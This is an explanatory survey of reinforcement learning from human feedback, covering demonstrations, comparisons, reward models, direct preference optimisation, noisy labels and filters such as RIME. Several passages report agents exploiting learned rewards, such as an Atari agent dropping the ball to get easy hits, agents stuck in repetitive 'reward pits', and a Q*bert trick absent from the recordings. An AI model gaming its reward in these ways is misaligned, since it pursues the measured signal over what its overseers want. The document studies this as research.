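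The case for demonstrations is stronger in robot manipulation. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), by Mandlekar and colleagues, covers six algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. One advantage it identifies is that robots can use human recordings to learn difficult, multi-stage tasks that were beyond the reinforcement-learning methods of the time. If trial and error can't find a successful grasp, a rater has no successful attempt to prefer. The study also tests recordings of varying quality, since a policy that only copies its demonstrators depends on their skill.

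### How much can a person convey in an hour?

Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour when they estimate human effort, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, so 750 two-way choices carry at most 750 bits. A predictable answer carries less, about 0.47 bits on average when the reward model already gives one option a probability of 90%. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1,190 bits an hour, but Ibarz and colleagues put the actual rate at a few hundred.

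A demonstrator in these games supplies 15 actions a second, or 54,000 an hour, each chosen from 18 possibilities. By the same calculation, demonstrations provide at most about 225,000 bits an hour, some 300 times the maximum for two-way comparisons. The actual amount is far lower, because a player who holds the joystick to the left for one second supplies the same action 15 times. Even so, Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

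These totals don't measure how useful the information is. A hundred more hours of the tester playing Pong would show more exactly how they lose, but not how to win. A comparison carries little information, but all of it is about what the rater wants.

Learning from comparisons can also be efficient in theory. Brown and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height. Each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. If the comparisons divide the possible weights at random, each one halves what is left, so seven eliminate 99% of them. Real comparisons do not halve the possibilities so reliably, and a deep network must also learn the features from images, which helps explain why the Atari agents needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

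### Ranking poor demonstrations

Someone who performs a task badly may still know which of their attempts was best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such judgments in a method called T-REX. It fits a reward model to recorded attempts ranked from worst to best, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons. An agent then trains on that reward with no further human input.

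A dozen recordings yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a deep network. T-REX therefore cuts many short clips from each recording, pairs clips from different recordings, and labels the one from the better attempt as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor game can contain a good ten seconds. But with thousands of pairs, the reward model can still learn which features become more common as the attempts improve, such as broken blocks in Breakout. It can then give a higher reward to behaviour that has more of those features than any recording does.

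For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The new agent beat the best recording in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best recording, and 587 in Enduro, compared with 84. An algorithm that copied the same recordings scored below their average in every game. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, so the scores overstate its typical performance.

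Such extrapolation can go wrong. In Hero, the best recording scored 13,235 and the T-REX agent scored 0. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards for long games without a decisive result, though the agent still lost by less than the best recording. In Q*bert, the agent scored 32,346 against a best recording of 800 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. This is a success under the game's rules, but a person who wanted the pyramid coloured in might not see it that way.

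When T-REX learned from recordings of novice players, ranked by true score rather than by human judges, it beat the best human recording in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In a separate test, crowd workers read a short description of each game's goal and ranked recordings of agents rather than novice players. Six workers judged each pair, and Brown and colleagues used the most common answer. Between 63% and 88% of the resulting rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

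T-REX can also work without explicit rankings if the demonstrator improves with practice. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by when the demonstrator made them, assuming that later attempts were better. In most cases, the results were comparable to those from true rankings.

A later method, D-REX, generates its own rankings, so it needs no rater, only a demonstrator who is better than random. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then degrades it by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks an attempt with 25% random actions above one with 50%, and passes these rankings to T-REX. The best D-REX agents outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. On a simulated running robot, the score rose from 188 to 973.

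The approach depends on randomness making behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. It also criticises both T-REX and D-REX for training the agent on a fixed reward, since the agent may reach situations absent from the recordings. Ranking remains in use, and *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX formula to a ranked subset of a larger collection of recordings.

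### Scores and relative corrections

A person can also tell an agent how to change an action without performing the right one. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative feedback. For example, the person might say "more to the left" without giving an angle. A neural network learns to predict these corrections and uses them to adjust the agent's actions during training, so the person doesn't have to watch every attempt. The corrections help the agent find the task's reward, which still defines success.

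Schiavi and colleagues compared relative corrections with good/bad scores and with demonstrations on two simulated tasks. In billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot. Programs supplied the feedback in place of people. Between 500 and 1,000 corrections cut the agent's training by about a third, and the same effect took five times as many scores. In the other task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. It needed either 350 to 500 corrections or almost ten times as many scores.

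The scoring rule explains much of this difference. In billiards, a shot counted as good only if its direction was within 5 degrees of the correct one. A random direction has about a 1 in 36 chance of counting as good, so most scores mark the shot as bad without showing which way to turn. A correction is informative even when the shot misses badly. This result doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparisons worked much better than scores on robots, because their scores were exact numbers for whole clips and did badly for different reasons.

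Demonstrations did best in the navigation task, where 50 to 100 were enough. Heading straight for the goal usually worked, and that strategy is easy to copy. In billiards, which has no such simple strategy, corrections worked as well as the same number of demonstrations, or slightly better.

Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, by choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but the researchers already knew the system. The task was also unusually easy to correct, since anyone can see which way a robot should turn to avoid a wall.

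Corrections worked best for small changes. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 human corrections raised it to 82%. In a building very different from the training environment, corrections that could turn the robot in any direction lowered its success rate from 68% to 61%.

### Why train through a reward model?

Researchers can use language models to test the contrast on tasks where people can both write and judge. For such a model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues started with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, asked people to compare pairs of summaries, and trained the model further on a reward fitted to their choices. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from models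 trained only to imitate, and to the human-written ones.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same sequence to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first wrote example answers for the model to copy, then ranked the model's own answers. Raters preferred the model trained on these rankings to the one trained only on the written examples. In both studies, demonstrations gave the model a starting point, as they had in the Atari experiments, and comparisons then improved its performance.

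Neither result shows that the reward model itself is necessary. Later methods train a policy directly on comparisons, making it more likely to produce the answer that the rater chose and less likely to produce the one they rejected. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the policy itself as a reward model. In its simplest version, if a policy is four times as likely to write summary A as summary B, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Training adjusts the policy to make these predictions fit the raters' choices.

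In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone should train a reward model first instead of fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond those comparisons, and using it to score new answers from the policy adds no human judgments. A robot that practises at least learns how its body and surroundings respond, but a language model has nothing similar to learn, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if policies and reward models can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact best fit.

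In practice, however, Swamy and colleagues found that a policy trained through a reward model did better than one trained directly on the comparisons. They used the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues and kept the model size, starting point, comparisons and optimiser the same for both routes. For the indirect route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new training pair. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the results, and the indirect route's advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of data grew. Even a policy already trained directly on the comparisons improved when a reward model fitted to those same comparisons ranked its new answers.

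Their explanation is that judging can be simpler to learn than doing. In a maze, for example, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy must learn which way to turn at every junction. With limited data, the simple rule is easier to learn accurately, and the policy can then learn the turns through practice. In effect, the reward model narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training searches among all policies.

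Several findings support this account. Reward models predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than policies used as reward models, although both started from the same network and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of practice texts brought almost no improvement, so the benefit did not come merely from more examples.

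Swamy and colleagues then tested cases where the advantage should disappear. When they asked for two-word summaries, which require little planning, the indirect route gained only about one percentage point. In another test, they made judging harder by scoring each summary on how well it matched the words, in order, of a particular human-written summary of the same text. A perfect judge would have to know that human-written summary, and could therefore write it out. In this test the reward model brought no improvement, even though further direct training still raised the score slightly.

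Both results fit the prediction but do not prove the explanation. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve, and all the tests used summarisation, mostly with a language model as the judge. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. They expect the advantage to grow on tasks that need longer planning and to vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine every choice the policy has to make.

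The case for non-expert raters depends on what a person can recognise, which may differ from what a neural network can learn from limited data. A rater may recognise good writing by standards that are hard for a network to learn, and a network could easily learn a rule, such as the force limit on a robot's joint, that no rater can check by watching a clip. Comparisons have the clearest advantage over demonstrations when judging is the easier task for both the rater and the network.

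## Why can an agent improve on judgments that are often wrong?

Someone who can tell a good clip from a bad one will still sometimes choose the wrong one because they press the wrong key, look away or forget which clip was on the left. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of clips, each showing one robot striding and another shuffling, and picks the shuffling robot by mistake 300 times. The reward model fits these answers best by giving striding the higher reward. An agent trained on that reward may learn to stride all the time, even though the rater was often wrong.

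This works if the slips are random errors, which occur equally often whatever the clips contain. A short calculation shows how much they cost.

### How flipped labels change the odds

Researchers call the recorded answer to a comparison a label. Let P be the probability that the rater prefers clip 1, and suppose that with probability e the rater gives the opposite answer by mistake. A label can then favour clip 1 in two ways. Either the rater prefers clip 1 and reports it correctly, with probability (1 − e)P, or the rater prefers clip 2 and slips, with probability e(1 − P). Together these give

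P(label favours clip 1) = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If a judge without mistakes would pick the better clip with probability P, and mistakes flip the label with probability e, the better clip is picked with probability (1 − e)P + e(1 − P). This exceeds one half by (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2). Mistakes shrink the better clip's lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, but it stays ahead as long as e is below one half. When e is exactly one half, both clips are equally likely to be picked, and above one half the worse clip is picked more often.

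A smaller lead is harder to tell apart from luck. When answers split nearly evenly, the average of n of them typically varies by about 0.5/√n. If the lead shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variation must also shrink to a tenth, which takes 100 times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². For the earlier example of a clean step and a shuffle, where P was 0.73, the table shows how many labels are needed for the lead to be twice the typical variation.

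| Share of labels flipped (e) | Chance that a label favours the better clip | Labels needed | Compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 30 | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 118 | 6.25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | 1,890 | 100 times |

The reward model averages over different pairs because one network has to fit all the labels at once. It therefore doesn't need 118 judgments of the same pair, which no rater would give. If many pairs contrast a clean step with a shuffle, the correct labels outweigh the mistaken ones.

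*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the answers of a noiseless rater. The paper reports that the results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, only slightly less closely. Its theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they fell mostly on pairs of clips with similar value, where choosing the wrong clip matters least.

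### An allowance for rater error

The agent adds up rewards, so their sizes matter as well as which clip ranks higher. Suppose two pairs of clips have true reward gaps of 1 and 5, and the rater flips 10% of labels. A reward model that uses the plain Bradley-Terry formula would estimate these gaps as about 0.78 and 2.1, even with unlimited labels for each pair. An agent choosing between one gain of 5 and four gains of 1 could then wrongly choose the four smaller gains, since four times 0.78 is more than 2.1.

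The remedy is to include the mistakes in the prediction. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers match the rater's real preference by luck, so only 5% of all labels are flipped. With e at 0.05, the formula above becomes

P(label favours clip 1) = 0.9P + 0.05

Suppose the rater chooses a clip to which the reward model gave a probability of only 0.001. Under the plain formula, the loss is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. With the allowance, the predicted probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05, or 0.0509, and the loss falls to about 3.0. That is roughly the largest loss any label can produce, however confident the model was.

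The effect on training is larger than it appears from these figures. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the predicted gap between two clips. In this example, the allowance for rater error reduces the slope from almost 1 to about 0.02, so a label that the model gives a very low probability has hardly any influence. This helps when the rater has made a mistake, but when the model is confident and wrong, it also weakens the correct label that should change the prediction.

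### What the argument assumes

The raters must be right more often than chance on each kind of pair of clips that matters. Someone who is right 90% of the time overall may still be wrong about most pairs that involve a particular trick. More labels from that person would strengthen the wrong conclusion, because the error depends on what the clips contain.

The clips must also vary enough to separate the possible reasons for a rater's choice. If every robot that takes clean steps also leans forward, no number of labels can show which of the two the rater likes. There must also be enough labels for the errors to average out, and it is hard to plan how many because nobody knows the error rate e in advance.

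### Simulated raters with built-in flaws

*B-Pref* has one error-free simulated rater and five that each have one flaw:

- The noisy rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The mistaken rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The short-sighted rater gives each instant 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about two-thirds of the weight.
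- The skipping rater discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The undecided rater calls a tie if the totals are close.

For the last two, the threshold is a tenth of the reward the current agent gets on average over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves.

The tests compare two algorithms on four tasks. Two tasks, Walker and Quadruped, require a simulated body to walk, and the other two require a robot arm to press a button or sweep a ball into a hole. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE has the agent explore by itself before the first question, then stores all its experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes. Each result summarises ten runs. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially with the robot arm.

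Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the mistaken rater and the noisy rater. The reward model uses the same formula as the noisy rater, so even the right formula for a rater's mistakes does not guarantee good training.

On Quadruped, ties and skips produced better agents than perfect labels did. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same kinds of rater, PEBBLE's average score on Quadruped was 620 with perfect labels, 743 with ties and 776 with skips. Each average covers five runs that varied widely, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

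A likely explanation is that a perfect rater has to pick a winner even when two clips have rewards of 10.0 and 10.1. The label is the same as it would be for rewards of 10 and 40, so it pushes the reward model to separate two clips that should have nearly equal rewards. A rater who is unsure can call a tie, which keeps the predicted rewards close and can therefore be more useful than the technically correct answer.

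*B-Pref* also reports only marginal gains from a test of the 0.9 and 0.05 allowance on Walker, with 500 labels from the mistaken rater. But the test used label smoothing, which applies the numbers to the labels instead of the model's predictions, so a label of 1 became 0.95. In the example above, smoothing lowers the loss only from 6.9 to about 6.6, and the label influences the model almost as strongly as before. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the allowance that caps the loss at 3.0.

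### Why a few wrong labels can do so much damage

According to the formula, a rater who flips 20% of labels needs to give about 1.8 times as many labels as one who flips 10%, so doubling the labels should more than make up for the difference. It did not in the results Cheng and colleagues report for PEBBLE. On Walker, where the maximum score is 1,000, the agent scored 749 with 500 labels at a 10% error rate and 656 with 1,000 labels at 20%. The loss was much greater on the button task, where the arm succeeded 93% of the time with 10,000 labels at 10% but only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels at 20%.

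The reward model can memorise mistakes. The formula assumes that wrong answers are averaged with right ones, but a neural network has far more adjustable numbers than a few hundred labels can determine. It can instead learn an exception for each wrong label, such as a high reward for one stumble. Those exceptions then affect its predictions for similar clips that nobody has judged.

The share of wrong labels also varies more by chance in small batches. In the 500-label Walker runs, the rater answers 50 questions at a time. At a 10% error rate, about one batch in eight contains at least eight wrong labels. If that happens in the first batch, the reward model starts as a poor approximation of the task.

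If early labelling mistakes reward a robot for leaning backwards, it practises doing so, and the next clips show more of it. Cheng and colleagues saw a related problem in PEBBLE. When 30% of the labels were wrong, performance dropped sharply as the agent moved from exploring by itself to training on the learned reward, because the faulty reward undid what the agent had learned.

Small errors in the reward can also add up over time. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average error of δ per time step can make the estimate of a policy's long-run value wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

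Methods designed to learn from very few labels can be especially sensitive to wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues tested three such extensions of PEBBLE. Some matched or beat it when few labels were wrong, but they became ineffective as the error rate rose. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case with one of them, MRN, which succeeded on the button task only 16% of the time with 10% of labels wrong and 2% of the time with 15% wrong. PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10% wrong, so the damage depends heavily on the training method and set-up, as well as on the rater.

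### How RIME filters suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to remove wrong labels before they can mislead the reward model. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that produces a high loss is therefore more likely to be wrong. Each time the reward model learns from the labels, RIME sorts them by their loss:

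1. It keeps labels whose loss is below a moving threshold.
2. It reverses labels whose loss is above about 6.9, meaning that the model gave the rater's answer a probability below 0.001.
3. It leaves out the labels in between, though it may bring them back later if the model's predictions change.

RIME rejects labels whose loss exceeds a threshold. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds 0.3, so the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 0.74. If a mistake reverses one of those answers, the model gives the reversed answer a probability of at most 0.26, and the loss is at least 1.35. A threshold just below 1.35 would then separate all the correct labels from the reversed ones. In practice, RIME estimates the maximum loss on correct labels from the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a margin, which shrinks during training, to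 avoid rejecting correct labels merely because they concern unfamiliar behaviour.

The filter depends on the reward model's first predictions, so RIME also gives that model a "warm start". Before any labels arrive, the agent explores and receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the reward model learns to predict that reward. The reward model and the policy are then already consistent when labeling begins, which makes the change to learned rewards less abrupt. On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 431. The warm start alone raised this to 483, the filter alone to 457, and both together to 741.

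The table compares four approaches when 30% of the labels are wrong. All but the first add a remedy to PEBBLE. In the Hammer task, a robot arm must hammer a screw into a wall.

| Method | Walker score | Quadruped score | Button success | Hammer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Drop the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
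| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The simpler filter in the third row did almost as well as RIME on Quadruped and the button task. However, the share of labels it dropped rose gradually to a maximum of 30%, exactly the share that was wrong, and nobody would know that share with human raters.

At moderate error rates, RIME follows the simple formula much more closely than PEBBLE does. On Walker, it scored 909 with 500 labels when 10% were wrong, and 894 with 1,000 labels when 20% were wrong. On the button task, it succeeded 99.9% of the time with 10,000 labels at a 10% error rate, and 93.4% of the time with 20,000 labels at a 20% error rate.

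At higher error rates, extra labels help less than the formula predicts. The formula implies that 4,000 labels at a 40% error rate are worth about as much as 1,000 at 30%. On Walker, RIME scored 741 with 1,000 labels at 30%, but only 501 with 5,000 labels at 40%, and 555 with 10,000. With 10,000 labels at 45%, it scored 313. It scored 217 with the same number of labels at 50%, where the labels are random, so much of the 313 may not be due to the rater.

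The way the filter selects labels may explain part of this. By the end of training on the button task, RIME kept a label only if the reward model gave the rater's answer a probability of at least about 0.49, so it kept almost no answers that contradicted the model's predictions. This works well if the model is mostly right, but if the model has learned something false, the filter removes the labels that could correct it and reverses those that contradict it most strongly.

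### A test with five students

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. They told the students only that the goal was to teach Hopper to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels to each of two agents, one trained with RIME and one with PEBBLE, without knowing which agent each clip came from. The RIME agents did significantly better, and RIME produced consecutive backflips.

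Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, but these disagreements probably weren't all random errors. If they had been, 100 labels would be worth only about four perfect ones under the formula, hardly enough to teach a backflip. Exploration and the warm start may have helped, but an agent can't learn from either which trick the rater wants. Many disagreements may have concerned clips of nearly equal value, or flips that the students preferred despite their lower scores under the expert's reward.

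### What later work says about filters

Later papers question whether filters are the right solution. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) argues that such methods need either prior knowledge of what correct preferences look like or extra training to spot false ones. It proposes a method meant to learn reliably without identifying the wrong labels. It also criticises blending comparisons to create more training data, because a false label can then spread to several new examples.

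*TREND* (2025) combines filtering with a few expert demonstrations to clean up labels from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. The demonstrations give the system some evidence about the task beyond the labels, but they require someone who can perform it. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes RIME as the leading method for filtering uniformly random errors, but tests it on errors that depend on the clips' content, which RIME's original tests mostly left out.

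### Alternatives to filtering

If the error rate is known, a training method can correct for it without identifying which labels are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that does this. It calculates the loss for the recorded label and for the opposite label, then combines the two so that the effect of wrong labels cancels out on average. The calculation divides by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, so it magnifies random variation as e approaches one half and is impossible when e equals one half. The guide suggests that most real data has an error rate between 5% and 20%.

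*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applies a similar correction to good/bad scores. The agents operate a computer, and a vision-language model judges from the final screenshot whether they completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan first measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes. If the judge misses 10% of successes and passes 20% of failures, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 1.14, for a pass and −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29, for a fail. On average, real successes then earn 1 and real failures earn 0.

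Across three sets of tasks, correcting the rewards raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The reason is less clear. With fixed error rates, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, which usually leaves the best policy unchanged, so the gain may come from how the training algorithm responds to negative rewards.

An engineer can also supply a rough initial reward, such as one based on how close the robot's hand is to an object. Cao and colleagues add a learned correction to this reward, so the comparisons only have to adjust it. On the button task, adding the rough reward raised MRN's success rate from 16% to 98.8% with 10% of labels wrong, and from 2% to 46% with 15% wrong. In another test, five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot opening a window, and the agent learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the screen also showed each clip's total reward, so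 the volunteers weren't relying only on the robot's movements.

Choosing better clips to compare can reduce the number of labels needed. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) found in *STAIR* that people watching a robot open a window tended to prefer clips from later in the attempt. Comparing a robot reaching for the handle with one already pulling it therefore reveals little about how to reach well. Their method pairs clips from similar stages of the task. With 500 error-free simulated labels on a door-opening task, agents trained this way succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 20% for PEBBLE. With 5,000 labels, the figures were 100% and 86%.

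## Which human errors teach the agent the wrong goal?

Suppose a rater compares two clips of a ball game. The true reward is 3 for clip A and 4 for clip B. The player hits the ball only in clip A, and the rater, who enjoys seeing the ball hit, adds 2 for it without noticing, so this rater values A at 5 and B at 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone judging by the true reward would choose A about 27% of the time, but this rater chooses it about 73%.

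More labels make the wrong answer more certain, because the rater's bonus for hitting the ball is a systematic error that stays the same size however many labels the rater gives. With one label, the chance that the majority favours A is 73%. With 11 labels it is about 95%, and with 101 the chance that B comes out ahead is less than one in a million. The reward model ends up scoring A higher by 1, when B should lead by 1. If the errors had been random and affected fewer than half of the labels, B would still have come out ahead.

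The bonus cancels out if both clips contain a hit, and it can't reverse a true lead of more than 2, so B would still usually win if it were worth 6. The rater may therefore agree with the true reward on most pairs. But the agent trains on the learned reward, so it looks for behaviour that earns the bonus. If the rater adds 2 for every hit, a clip with five hits and nothing else of value scores 10, which beats both A and B.

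### What human raters rewarded in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues looked for human errors that teach the agent the wrong goal in their Atari experiments. With a simulated rater, an agent can do badly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to earn the predicted reward. With a human rater, it may also do badly because the rater gives a wrong answer by mistake or wants something other than a high score.

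The researchers had simulated raters give wrong answers at various rates. The human raters were wrong 5% to 10% of the time, and simulated mistakes at those rates did little harm in most games, but wrong labels did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

To study the goals, they plotted the reward model's predictions against the game's score. If the two agree apart from their scale and zero point, the points fall on a straight line. The models trained on human labels failed this test in three games:

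- In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score doesn't punish deaths, and the agent learned to play passively.
- In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. It was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

Random mistakes can't easily explain the poor results in Pong and Breakout, since simulated mistakes at the same rate did little harm in those games. The Pong agent trained by people still improved significantly with more labels. An agent rewarded for hitting the ball can learn much of the game, because it has to hit the ball to win.

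Human labels were also less precise in Q*bert. The reward model trained on them didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but its predictions matched the score well over 1,000 steps. Missing such a small difference is much less serious than rewarding the wrong event.

### Reward pits

The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but Ibarz and colleagues found that they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, although it might have been expected to help in games where points are hard to find.

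For example, suppose the character must climb a ladder to reach a key, and the rater prefers clips in which it walks towards the ladder. If the reward model gives 1 for each approach and 0 for walking away, the agent can get a total reward of 100 by going back and forth 100 times. If the model gave -1 for walking away, each round trip would add up to 0. The rater therefore has to penalise retreats as consistently as they favour approaches, while seeing only 1.7 seconds at a time.

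In Beamrider, a shooting game, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on simulated labels. Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because the raters gave the agent credit for useful steps before it scored. On Ant, human raters' preference for an upright robot had helped in a similar way. Favouring intermediate steps can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward without going on to the next step. The evidence on individual games is limited, because the comparison of learned rewards with scores used only one human-labelled run per game.

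### Can a filter catch errors that depend on the clips?

RIME, the filter described earlier, treats a label as suspect if its loss is high. This can backfire when the error is systematic. In the ball example, once the reward model has learned the bonus, a label that favours A has a loss of about 0.31, while one that correctly favours B has a loss of about 1.31. A filter that removes the labels with the highest loss would therefore remove the correct ones first.

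*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a January 2026 study by Li, Kethireddy and Das, tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips contain. The simulated raters began with perfect labels, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of them according to one of several rules:

- Similarity errors fall mainly on clips that look alike. One version compares the raw recordings, and another compares short summaries of them made by a neural network.
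- Force errors fall on pairs in which the robot uses much more force at its joints in one clip than in the other.
- Near-tie errors fall on pairs to which the current reward model gives almost equal totals.
- Hybrid errors combine the near-tie rule with one of the others.

The main tests used three simulated bodies that had to walk or run. The table gives RIME's average score over five runs when 30% of labels were wrong.

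| Type of error | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar recordings | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar summaries | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Near-tie | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Near-tie and force | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Near-tie and similar recordings | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Near-tie and similar summaries | 267 | 433 | 150 |

Random errors did the least damage on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but on Walker most other types of error did less damage than random errors. Scores varied widely between runs, with random errors on Walker giving 363 and a standard deviation of 177, so small differences mean little. Cheng and colleagues had reported 741 for RIME at the same error rate, so the 2026 study's scores are best compared only with each other.

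Wrong labels are hard for the filter to detect when the reward model predicts nearly equal values for the two clips. If it gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, a right label and a wrong one both have a loss of 0.69. These errors usually matter little if the clips' true values are also close, but early in training the reward model may predict nearly equal values for a good clip and a terrible one.

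Li and colleagues also tested three robot-arm tasks. With 10% of labels wrong, all five types of content-dependent error did more damage than random error on all three tasks. For these tasks, the researchers replaced force errors with errors on pairs that differed greatly in how far the robot's hand moved. At higher error rates, these movement errors were often less harmful than random ones. Force errors had also done less damage than random ones on Walker. The researchers suggest that the filter can learn that labels on clips with large forces are unreliable.

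According to the abstract, methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings, but the study's final scores for the walking and running tasks are more mixed. Across seven types of content-dependent error and four error rates, RIME scored higher than all three unfiltered methods in 20 of 28 cases on Quadruped and 15 of 28 on Walker, but in only 4 of 28 on HalfCheetah.

In another test, vision-language models replaced the simulated rater. The smallest model gave wrong answers on 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, but the agent trained on its answers did far better than one trained with 46% random errors. Most mistakes were on pairs of images that showed the pole at nearly the same angle. Two larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes did more harm than random errors. The results for the larger models each came from a single run.

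Li and colleagues improved on RIME by giving less weight to the pairs a rater was likely to misjudge. The method requires knowing what kind of mistake the rater makes, which they call a strict assumption. They haven't yet measured how often real non-experts make the errors they simulated.

### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

A rater may give different feedback for the same action at different times. Someone training a robot to walk might praise it for crawling at first, stop once crawling becomes routine, and criticise crawling after the robot has learned to shuffle. Zhang and colleagues call the fading praise "diminishing returns". TAMER, which fits one model to all the feedback so far, assumes that feedback for an action doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

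MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's numerical feedback does depend on that policy, and introduced a method called COACH to make use of it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy usually does in the same situation:

advantage = value of the action − average value under the current policy

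Suppose crawling is worth 2 and shuffling is worth 5. If the robot always crawls, its average is 2, so a first shuffle has an advantage of 3 and deserves strong praise. When the robot shuffles half the time, its average is 3.5, so shuffling has an advantage of 1.5 and crawling −1.5. Once it always shuffles, shuffling has an advantage of 0 and crawling −3. The rater's fading praise and later criticism match these numbers.

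COACH is an actor-critic method. These methods use one part to choose actions and another to judge them, and COACH replaces the judging part with a person's feedback. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. A method that treated feedback as ordinary reward would count fading praise as a drop in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, warns that ignoring how people give feedback can make an agent forget what it has learned.

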